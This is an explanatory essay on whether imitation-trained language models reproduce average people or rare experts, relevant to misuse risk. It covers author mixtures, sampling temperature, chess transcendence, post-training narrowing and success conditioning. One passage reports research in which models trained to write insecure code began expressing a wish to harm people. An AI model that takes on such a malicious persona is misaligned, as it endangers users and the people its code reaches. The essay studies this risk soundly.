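# Do Imitation-Trained AI Models Reproduce Typical People or Rare Experts in Causing Harm?

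## What does it mean for a model to imitate people, and which people?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network until it predicts text that many people have already written, including books, forum threads, manuals, news reports and fiction. If someone gives the model the start of a beginner's forum post about a home internet connection that keeps dropping, it will probably continue with the sort of advice those posts attract, such as restarting the router or moving it nearer the window. If the same model is given the first page of a network engineer's fault report, the continuation is more likely to contain measurements, a suspected cause and a way to check it. The continuations differ because the opening text determines what kind of author's next words the model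 has to predict.

An imitation-trained model is trained only to predict what people wrote or did next. Most of the people who wrote its training text are neither dangerous nor unusually able, but a few know a great deal about weapons-related science, manipulating others or breaking into computers. How much harm the model could do therefore depends on whose behaviour it reproduces, and saying that it "imitates humans" doesn't specify whose.

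### A mixture of authors

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on all the tokens so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Since many different people wrote the training text, the distribution is a mixture. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write it as an integral over the hidden states of authors. For a finite list of authors the integral becomes a weighted sum:

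$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\; p(x \mid c, a)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $x$ is a possible continuation, and $a$ is an author with particular beliefs, moods and aims. The weight $p(a \mid c)$ is the probability, given $c$, that $a$ is the one writing. The other factor is the probability that $a$ would continue with $x$. Drawing from the mixture amounts to picking an author and then letting that author write.

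The model learns this mixture without author labels, through a training objective that penalises it by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70% of authors continue a sentence one way and 30% another. A model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning the two continuations probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. If it assigns 0.99 to the majority's choice, its average penalty more than doubles, because it gives the other 30% of cases a probability of only 0.01. The objective therefore rewards matching the whole spread of human behaviour, including the less common choices. Kang and colleagues note that in the ideal case, with representative data and training run to convergence, the model's distribution approaches that of human authors.

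Real training falls short of ideal imitation, and it weights people by how much of the training text they wrote. Someone who has never posted anything has no weight, while a prolific technical writer may count for thousands of ordinary people. The base distribution, meaning the spread of outputs an imitator gives before anything steers it, is therefore already a skewed sample of humanity.

### Four readings of "imitates humans"

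Suppose a thousand people answer the question about the dropped connection. Six hundred say to restart the router, 390 offer various guesses, and ten are engineers who find the fault.

The *average person* is a composite whose skill equals the mean of the thousand. There may be no such person, and drawing from a mixture of people does not produce one. The *most common behaviour*, or mode, is to say "restart the router" every time. A program comes close to this if it always takes the most probable next token. A *random draw from the population* gives the router advice 60% of the time and the engineer's diagnosis 1% of the time, so a model answering a million such questions would give the diagnosis about ten thousand times.

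A *draw given evidence about the author* behaves quite differently. By Bayes' rule, the weight on an author is proportional to that author's share of the data multiplied by how probable the text so far would be if that author had written it:

$$p(a \mid c) \propto p(a)\; p(c \mid a)$$

If the text so far contains a passage that an engineer is 200 times as likely to write as anyone else, the odds that the author is an engineer rise from 1:99 to 200:99. The probability rises from one in a hundred to about two in three, without any retraining. Researchers call this conditioning, which means giving the model information that makes some kinds of author or outcome more probable. The skill tail, the small share of people who do a task far better than most, can be tiny in the base distribution and still make up most of a conditional one.

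A small experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows the difference between a mixture and a blend. Andreas generated an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles from three equally common types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets. Andreas then trained a small network on the articles without author labels. Of the articles the network produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believed both. If the network had blended all the authors together, mixed articles would have far outnumbered the rest. After five tokens, a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to its average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time.

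Those authors differed in belief rather than skill. The clearest example for skill comes from chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter network to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games. The network was not given the rules or the players' ratings. Yet a classifier using its internal activations could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The network evidently needed some estimate of the players' skill to predict their moves well.

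Karvonen then altered the model's estimate of the players' skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model won only 16.7% of the time against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Adding the internal direction that corresponded to high skill raised this to 43.2%. One possible explanation, according to Karvonen, is that the model treated the random moves as evidence of bad players and so predicted more bad play. In games with a normal opening, adding the direction raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the data was already stronger than the model, which left little room for improvement. A model's default output can therefore greatly understate its ability, but changing the supposed author cannot produce skill the model never acquired. Skill is also easier to measure in chess,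 where players have ratings and every move is recorded, than in prose.

The evidence about the author can also be explicit. *Allie*, the chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), receives both players' ratings at the start of each game, on a scale from 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. A rating of 2500 prompts the model to imitate a player at the 99.6th percentile on the website Lichess. Imitating only successful attempts applies the same principle, but the label describes the outcome instead of the player.

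Ordinary prompts specify whom to imitate less precisely than ratings do. Kang and colleagues point out that a few stated traits describe a broad subset of people and leave nearly everything else about the individual unspecified. For example, "a chemist" could be a professor or a struggling undergraduate.

### Skill and harmful intent

Discussions of whether a model reaches "the dangerous few" often conflate two rare traits, high skill and the wish to do serious harm. Most virologists and professional security testers are highly skilled and wish nobody ill, while someone who posts furious threats may want to do serious harm but be unable to carry them out. An expert practitioner of harm has both traits. If one author in a hundred had the skill, one in a thousand had the intent, and the traits were independent, one in 100,000 would have both.

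They may well not be independent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying there is evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. He adds that most individual bad actors are disturbed people, and that the unskilled among them might gain most from AI.

That last remark matters more here than any correlation, because skill and intent do not have to come from the same author. A user can supply the intent while the model continues the text as a well-meaning specialist would, and the combination is as dangerous as if one person had supplied both. The one-in-100,000 figure would then be irrelevant, since skill is the only rare thing the model has to reproduce. The reverse also happens, as when a novel's villain has terrible intentions but only the technical knowledge the novelist put on the page.

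### From inferred authors to personas

The view that a language model infers an author and continues in that author's manner took shape in 2022, when Andreas argued that predicting the next word well requires a model to represent, at least partially, the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. His example is a sentence that begins by claiming that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model must predict what else someone with that belief would believe, although hardly anybody in the data holds it. In principle, then, a model can imitate rare authors. But Andreas pointed out that real models often contradict themselves within a paragraph in ways that no coherent author would.

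In the same year, writers on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) began to describe the model as a simulator and the characters it produces as simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues developed this into an account of chatbots as role-play. They argue that the model maintains a distribution over characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than settling on one at the outset, and that this distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never chose an object. If asked for the answer again, the answerer may name a different object that is equally consistent with all the earlier replies.

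Later experiments provide stronger evidence that models make these inferences than that they act on them. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could tell from the internal states of six models, and from base versions too, whether the sender of a message wanted something recognised or evaluated. Three of the six models failed to act on that information by default.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, gave the idea its current name in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), though they don't claim to have originated it. In their account, a model learns to simulate many personas (characters, real or fictional, including fictional AIs) during pre-training, the initial imitation stage. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Part of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming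 tasks also began to express a wish to harm people. The persona selection model explains this as a change in the character being simulated, since someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in general.

*R$^2$A* (2026) offers the most useful refinement for questions of skill by separating persona selection from persona realisation. Selection determines which character the context calls up, and realisation determines how the model performs that character. The model might perform a character poorly even when the prompt has selected the right one. Marks and colleagues similarly concede that the underlying model's abilities limit how well it can do what a persona would do.

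None of this determines what mechanism a network learns when it imitates many people, and the proposals are guesses. It might learn separate models of individual people and use whichever fits the prompt, in which case it would interpolate between individuals and still resemble a typical human. It might learn a range of human types, each with access to some knowledge and not other knowledge, so that expertise is available only when the network imitates the kind of person who has it. Or it might learn one general reasoner with pooled knowledge, plus a model of what the supposed writer knows and would say. The last possibility is the worrying one, because such a network could combine the knowledge of many specialists in a way that no author in the data did.

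Predicting what everyone writes is harder than being any one of those writers, which suggests that a model pools at least some of their abilities. Shanahan and colleagues say the simulator is at least as capable as all its characters combined. Karvonen's results also fit poorly with the idea that a model stores a catalogue of separate people, since a single internal direction made the same small chess network play better or worse. But a model could show all these abilities across many prompts without being able to combine them in response to one, and a chess model is weak evidence about how large language models store knowledge of chemistry.

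### Post-training

The models that companies deploy are no longer pure imitators, because they also go through post-training, which means all training after the imitation stage. This includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of an assistant carrying out requests, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely whether or not a person ever produced them. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training gives the model a single consistent voice, so that the personality it produces hardly depends on the context. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models on human conversations. The base versions predicted human text about as well as their own output, while the tuned versions predicted their own output very well and human text markedly less well.

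Much of what a model learns by imitation survives post-training. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), internal directions for character traits form early in pre-training and still steer the finished model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that early training on a persona may have little visible effect at first. A model whose pre-training included material about a desired persona from the start scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, and chance could explain that gap. Most of the difference between the two models appeared only after post-training.

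Marks and colleagues show that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer predicts text the way its base model does. They gave it a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to favour and a harmful one it tends to avoid, and had it complete the *user's* sentence. It chose the outcome leading to the favoured task 88% of the time and the outcome leading to the harmful task 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model typically gave each outcome about even odds, as a plain predictor of coin flips should.

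Whether post-training also creates new skill is less clear. Marks and colleagues cite work in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were uncommon in pre-training data, and other work in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They also note that networks have reached superhuman play at chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy. Any reassurance from the ordinariness of human behaviour applies only to the abilities a model got from humans.

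Some people find the idea of imitating humans reassuring. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on an AI alignment forum, raises the possibility of persuading every serious laboratory that superhuman systems are too dangerous to run and that "we should stick to imitating humans". Much of this policy's appeal rests on the disputed inference that because typical human behaviour is not catastrophic, a model that imitates humans is not catastrophic either.

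## Does a model that is not asked for an expert behave like the average person?

When nobody specifies an author, a model's output depends on the mixture of authors it has learned and on how the program picks words. In a simple case, picking words in proportion to their learned probabilities gives exactly the average score of the people who wrote the data. If the program favours the most probable words, the same model can outperform all of those people, or miss an answer that only a few of them knew.

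Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved the basic results in *Transcendence* and tested them on chess. They call anyone who produced training data an "expert", however unskilled, and say an imitator *transcends* its experts when it earns a higher average reward than the best of them.

### Sampling from the mixture as trained

Suppose $k$ authors all answer the same questions. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that author $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mixture that an ideal imitator learns is then the plain average of the authors:

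$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Write $R(f)$ for the average reward that $f$ earns. Reward is linear in these probabilities, which means that mixing the authors' answers mixes their scores in the same proportions:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed its largest value, so the best author always does at least as well as the imitator. If three authors get 50%, 60% and 90% of the questions right, their imitator gets 67%. The proof holds even with unlimited data and a network that can fit any function, so the same limit would apply to a larger model.

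The proof also assumes that the author of each answer is drawn uniformly at random from the whole group, whatever the question. Real text doesn't fit this assumption, because people write more about what they know. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an imitator might beat its best author without this assumption, and they leave that case for later work.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers training data in which some authors are more likely than others to write about a given question. For example, a lawyer might answer 90% of legal questions and 10% of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist the reverse, so each scores 50% on an even mix. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that imitates them also scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model's score on legal questions is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1,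 or 82%, and its score on chemistry is the same. It therefore scores 82% on the even mix, higher than either author, without being told to answer as an expert.

For two authors $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is author $a$'s expected reward on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ is the one answering it. The better author on a question must also tend to be the likelier author. When authorship is uniform the second bracket is always zero, which agrees with the earlier proof.

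A test of this idea used invented facts about fictional people and places, divided into 5,000 clusters. Each simulated author knew only some clusters and wrote mostly about those. With enough authors, a small language model trained on their text could reach near-perfect accuracy, even when each author knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as authors kept more strictly to the clusters they knew.

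Combining different authors' knowledge was harder. In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter model answered questions that required one fact from each of two authors' clusters. It had learned nearly all the single facts but got only 34% of the combined questions right, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. This is some support for the worry that a model can combine the knowledge of specialists who never worked together, although facts in a synthetic table are much easier to combine than the parts of a real technical project.

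### Low temperature as a vote

Even when the question says nothing about its author, a program can get more out of the mixture by changing how it samples. The usual control is *temperature*, written $\tau$, which reshapes the learned probabilities $p$ before the program draws from them:

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the network's learned probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable answer even more likely. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0.1 changes them to 98% and 2%. Close to zero, the program always picks the most probable answer.

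In the uniform mixture, an answer's probability is simply the share of authors who would give it. Picking the most probable answer therefore amounts to holding a vote among the authors. A plurality is enough to win, and the winning answer needn't have more than half the votes. (In prose the vote takes place one token at a time, so people who agree on an answer but word it differently can split their support.)

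Zhang and colleagues show that a model can beat the best author at some sufficiently low temperature if and only if this vote beats that author. The vote can win even with a single author. If someone usually gives the best answer but sometimes responds at random, the best answer is still the most common in their data, and a low-temperature imitator leaves out the random mistakes. The vote can also win with several authors who each know one subject and guess at the rest, because the guesses are spread across different answers and the best answer is still the most common.

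Their chess experiment tested this by training networks of 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records from Lichess. They trained each network only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received only the moves and the result, unlike the chess models conditioned on players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

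At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network with the 1000 cap had thus learned from players at least 500 points weaker than itself. At a temperature of 1, neither network surpassed its cap, as the theory predicts. The network with the 1500 cap didn't surpass its cap at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games played by the network with the 1000 cap and compared its low-temperature moves with its moves at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so voting removes many of the blunders.

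The failure of the third network is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a lack of diversity in the data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does, because stronger players tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the data with higher caps. But this trend covers only three datasets and mostly openings and endgames, and skill changed along with diversity. A limit on how well a network of this size can learn chess from written moves would also explain why two networks stopped at about 1500 and the third never passed it.

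Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### When the crowd shares a mistake

Suppose 3 out of 100 authors are experts who know the right answer to a question. If the other 97 each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote among the authors, because it gets three votes and every other answer gets one. If 60 of the 97 instead share one wrong answer, perhaps a popular misconception, and the remaining 37 still differ from one another, the shared wrong answer wins by 60 votes to 3. The table gives the probability that the model produces the right answer in each case.

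| Temperature | 97 different wrong answers | 60 share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 0.00003% |

At temperature 1, the model does equally badly with either crowd. Lowering the temperature makes it much better than the typical author when the crowd's errors are scattered, but almost certain to be wrong when sixty people share the same wrong answer. Even four people who share a wrong answer are enough to outvote three experts. A model's default output therefore leaves out scattered errors, but also rare insights that the crowd contradicts.

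The experts' view can still make up more of the training text than the misconception, but only if each of the three experts writes more than twenty times as much on the question as each of the sixty people who share the misconception. That is plausible for a technical topic that laypeople never discuss, but much less so for one on which everybody has an opinion.

In a simulation by Abreu and colleagues, voting worked well when errors were independent. With 100 simulated authors who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model that always chose the most probable answer got over 80% right, while at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The researchers assigned each author's errors at random, but they point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

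*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on shared errors. Krestnikov trained small networks on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with that of *every* error the generator could have made. A network that only copies frequencies scores 50% on this test.

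Against random errors, the correct solution received 59.0% in a network of 86 million parameters, and smaller networks did not favor it. Against the consistent false rule, it received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the network's size. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The correct solution was slightly favored over a different false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, so making an error consistent doesn't always remove the advantage of the correct solution.

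The same network appears far better at telling truth from error when the correct solution is compared only with the one wrong solution that the data contained. The correct solution then receives 77.6%. Much of this apparent preference for truth arises because the network spreads the probability of an error over the many forms an error could take. Similarly, the three experts in the example of the hundred authors win because their rivals disagree with one another.

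Voting among whole models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. These voters are models rather than human authors, and some of their shared errors may come from similar training.

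### How post-training narrows the answers

A chatbot's default output can resemble a vote even if nobody lowers the temperature, because post-training can sharpen the distribution too. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer then trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that those people have a *typicality bias*: they favor familiar text even when it is no better. (This is a different Zhang from the first author of the chess study.)

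To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts from a public dataset in which raters had given both answers the same mark for correctness. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to receive the higher mark for helpfulness. They describe the raters' reward as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's distribution, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Their estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

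Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. Under that penalty the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, only the first factor matters, and it has the same effect as a temperature of $1/\gamma$. For example, if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, post-training acts like a temperature of 0.5. The measured values of $\alpha$ are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the estimates used probability per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

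The second factor favours rare experts when raters can recognise their answers. In the hundred-author example, an exponent of 2 turns odds of 20 to 1 against the experts into 400 to 1. Raters can overcome those odds by rewarding the expert answer about $6\beta$ more than the popular one, since $\ln 400$ is about 6. If they can't tell which answer is right, the more familiar one remains more likely. Post-training can therefore make expert answers more common where raters are able to check them, and less common where they aren't.

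In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the narrowing in Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, on 15 tasks, and compared how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the version trained to answer directly kept 34%. Models that went from the base model to reinforcement learning without first imitating example answers or learning from preferences kept 93%.

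The reasoning version lost most of its diversity while imitating the output of just two other models, before any training on preferences. So typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, and a narrow set of examples seems to have mattered more in this case.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% at the first attempt and the reasoning version solved 93%, but with 16 attempts every version solved between 94% and 97%. Post-training mainly made the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. But on a test of following instructions, 83% of the diversity loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, so the model had also stopped giving many good answers.

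Repeated attempts also matter for rare skill. A person who draws 100 answers at temperature 1 from the crowd with the shared misconception has a 95% chance of seeing the experts' answer at least once. After sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.5, the chance falls to 22%. In both cases, seeing the experts' answer helps only a person who can recognise that it is right.

Prompts can restore part of the lost diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking the model for several answers with their probabilities recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the collapse on their own, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which is weak evidence about other prompts. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), instruction-tuned models that collapsed to one answer when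 asked for a random draw could still describe the intended distribution correctly.

Different companies' models also tend to give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured their similarity on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

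Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated texts are too easy a comparison. Responses to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas had similarity scores of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this correction.

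The results also lack a comparison with people. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, and a random group of writers might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid human respondents but didn't use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The existing results show that models agree with one another, but not whether they are more uniform than the people they learned from.

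In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 models, 80.5% of the responses used the river metaphor, and the rest used many other images. The less common images came largely from five models that tended to offer a list of metaphors. Rewording the request, for instance by asking the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share across twelve topics from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the researchers could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

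## How far does conditioning on success move an imitator toward the best performers?

If the training data records how well each attempt went, a user can steer an imitator toward good performance by asking for the behaviour that went with good results, without naming any author. Depending on the task, the imitator may then perform nearly as well as the best people in the data, outperform them, or perform about the same as before.

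Conditioning on success comes from reinforcement learning, where an episode is an agent's complete attempt at a task and its return is the total reward earned during that attempt. Most reinforcement learning algorithms search for actions that raise the return. Return-conditioned imitation instead uses the return as a label, much as Allie uses a chess player's rating.

Jürgen Schmidhuber set out this approach in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). In a companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned it into a working algorithm that trains agents to follow commands, such as to earn a certain total reward in a certain time. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) proposed a closely related method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They explained that weak attempts are useful training data because an attempt that fails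 to do well is still a perfect example of how to earn a mediocre return. They reported that their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

The best-known version is the work of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, who used the same kind of network as a language model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each moment in each recorded episode, compute the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from then until the end.
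2. Write the episode as a sequence that repeats return-to-go, state, action.
3. Train the network to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence.
4. To use the network, supply a starting state and a high target return. Carry out the action it produces, subtract the reward earned from the target, and repeat until the episode ends.

On every task they examined, the return that the network earned was highly correlated with the return they requested.

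Success conditioning is the yes-or-no case, in which the developer trains a model to imitate only successful attempts by people or a model. Developers often use it in the post-training of language models. They have the model write many answers, keep those that are correct or that people rated highly, and train the model to imitate them.

### What a success reveals about the author

Suppose that 1% of authors are experts who succeed at a difficult task half the time, and that everyone else succeeds 2% of the time. A randomly chosen author then succeeds 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.48% of the time. Experts account for 0.5 percentage points of that, so a successful author has a 0.5/2.48, or about 20%, chance of being an expert. An author who has succeeded once has about an 11.7% chance of succeeding again on a second try.

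Each additional independent success multiplies the odds that the author is an expert by 25, because experts succeed 25 times as often as other people. The last column of the table shows how many of 10,000 authors would succeed every time if each made the stated number of attempts.

| Known successes | Share who are experts | Success rate at the next attempt | Authors out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
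| 0 | 1% | 2.48% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 11.7% | 248 |
| 2 | 86% | 43% | 29 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 49.7% | 13 |

After one success, the imitator still performs far below expert level, because ordinary authors are so numerous that they make up four-fifths of those who succeeded. After two successes, most of the gap has closed. More evidence from the user can't raise the success rate above 50%, because it only makes it more certain that the author is an expert, and experts fail half the time.

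Making experts rarer delays this process, but a few successes can still outweigh their rarity. If only one author in 10,000 were an expert, a single success would raise the success rate only from 2.0% to 2.1%, but four successes would make it 97.5% likely that the author was an expert. The rarity of a skill is therefore weak protection when evidence of the skill is easy to supply and the model has learned to connect the two.

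### Doing better than anyone in the data

The 50% ceiling applies when success is evidence only about who is writing, but it can disappear when the success label also helps the model tell good actions from bad ones. Chen and colleagues showed this in a small simulated world called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and ends in a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key.

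The training data came from an agent that moved at random and succeeded in 3.1% of episodes. After training on 10,000 episodes, a plain imitator succeeded 1.6% of the time and a return-conditioned one 94.6% of the time. An imitator trained only on the successful episodes did about as well, at 95.1%. The data contained no expert, but every successful episode included picking up the key, so conditioning on success made that action far more likely.

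Text is like Key-to-Door in that actions have predictable consequences, because adding a given word to a passage always produces the same longer passage. If success depended only on the finished text, a perfect success-conditioned model would succeed every time, because it would produce only texts that count as successes. But to do this on a new problem, the model would need to recognise which continuations lead to a right answer. A model that has learned only to distinguish experts from other authors stays at 50%. Real language models presumably fall somewhere in between, and where they fall probably varies by task.

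### How much one round can gain

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out exactly what success conditioning achieves. Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the base distribution, which reinforcement learning researchers call the behaviour policy, chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of eventual success after that action, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions that the base distribution would choose. Bayes' rule then gives the success-conditioned policy:

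$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every situation:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_+}[Q(s,a)] - V(s)}{V(s)} \;=\; \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

The left side is the relative improvement from making one choice with the new policy and then following the old one. The middle term is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is the squared proportional change in each action's probability, averaged over the old policy. Russo calls the right side *action-influence*. It is large when the choice of action greatly affects the chance of success, relative to the average chance.

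The proof starts from the fact that conditioning multiplies each action's probability by $Q/V$, a proportional change of $Q/V - 1$. The average square of that change is the variance of $Q$ divided by $V^2$. The average of $Q$ under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]/V$. Subtracting $V$ and dividing by $V$ gives the same expression.

The example of the experts confirms the identity if the action is the choice of which kind of author makes the attempt:

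- The relative improvement is (0.1168 − 0.0248)/0.0248, which is 3.71.
- The experts' probability rises by a factor of 20.16 and everyone else's falls to 0.806 of its old value. The chi-squared divergence is therefore 0.01 × 19.16² + 0.99 × 0.194², which is also 3.71.
- The variance of the success rate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.48², or 0.00228. Dividing by 0.0248² again gives 3.71.

The presence of experts makes the previous example favourable to conditioning on success. Russo also describes a one-off choice between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If people choose each option equally often, their overall success rate is 50%. Imitating only the successes raises it to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better option. An observer would need about 230 independent successes from the same option to be 99% sure it was the better one, compared with three to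 identify an expert in the previous example.

Conditioning on success moves an imitator furthest toward the best performers in tasks that only a few people can do, which include much specialist work. It moves the imitator less when circumstances largely decide the outcome, because a successful attempt is then weak evidence of skill.

Russo also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it barely changes the policy, and a developer can detect this by measuring how far the policy moved, without running new attempts. In tasks with many steps, the total relative improvement is at least as large as the action-influence at the start, and it can be much larger because the gains from successive choices compound.

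A developer can also repeat the process by training on the new model's successes. In the expert example, each round multiplies the odds of imitating an expert by 25, so three rounds raise the success rate to 49.7%. If the developer collects fresh attempts after every small update, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Luck and badly chosen labels

Some successes are luck. Of the 248 authors in the table who succeeded once, 198 were ordinary people who happened to do well. Similarly, training a model on sales conversations that ended in a purchase selects for skilled salespeople, but also for customers who would have bought anyway.

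*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling problem in which a model conditioned on success does badly because it imitates people who were lucky. The training data contains three options in equal numbers: one that always pays 1, and two gambles. If a user requests a return of 1, the model imitates everyone who received 1. Two-thirds of them took the safe option, and one-third took a gamble that happened to pay off. That gamble loses 2.5 on average, so the model's average reward is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or −0.17. More data doesn't help, because lucky gamblers would still make up a third of those who received 1.

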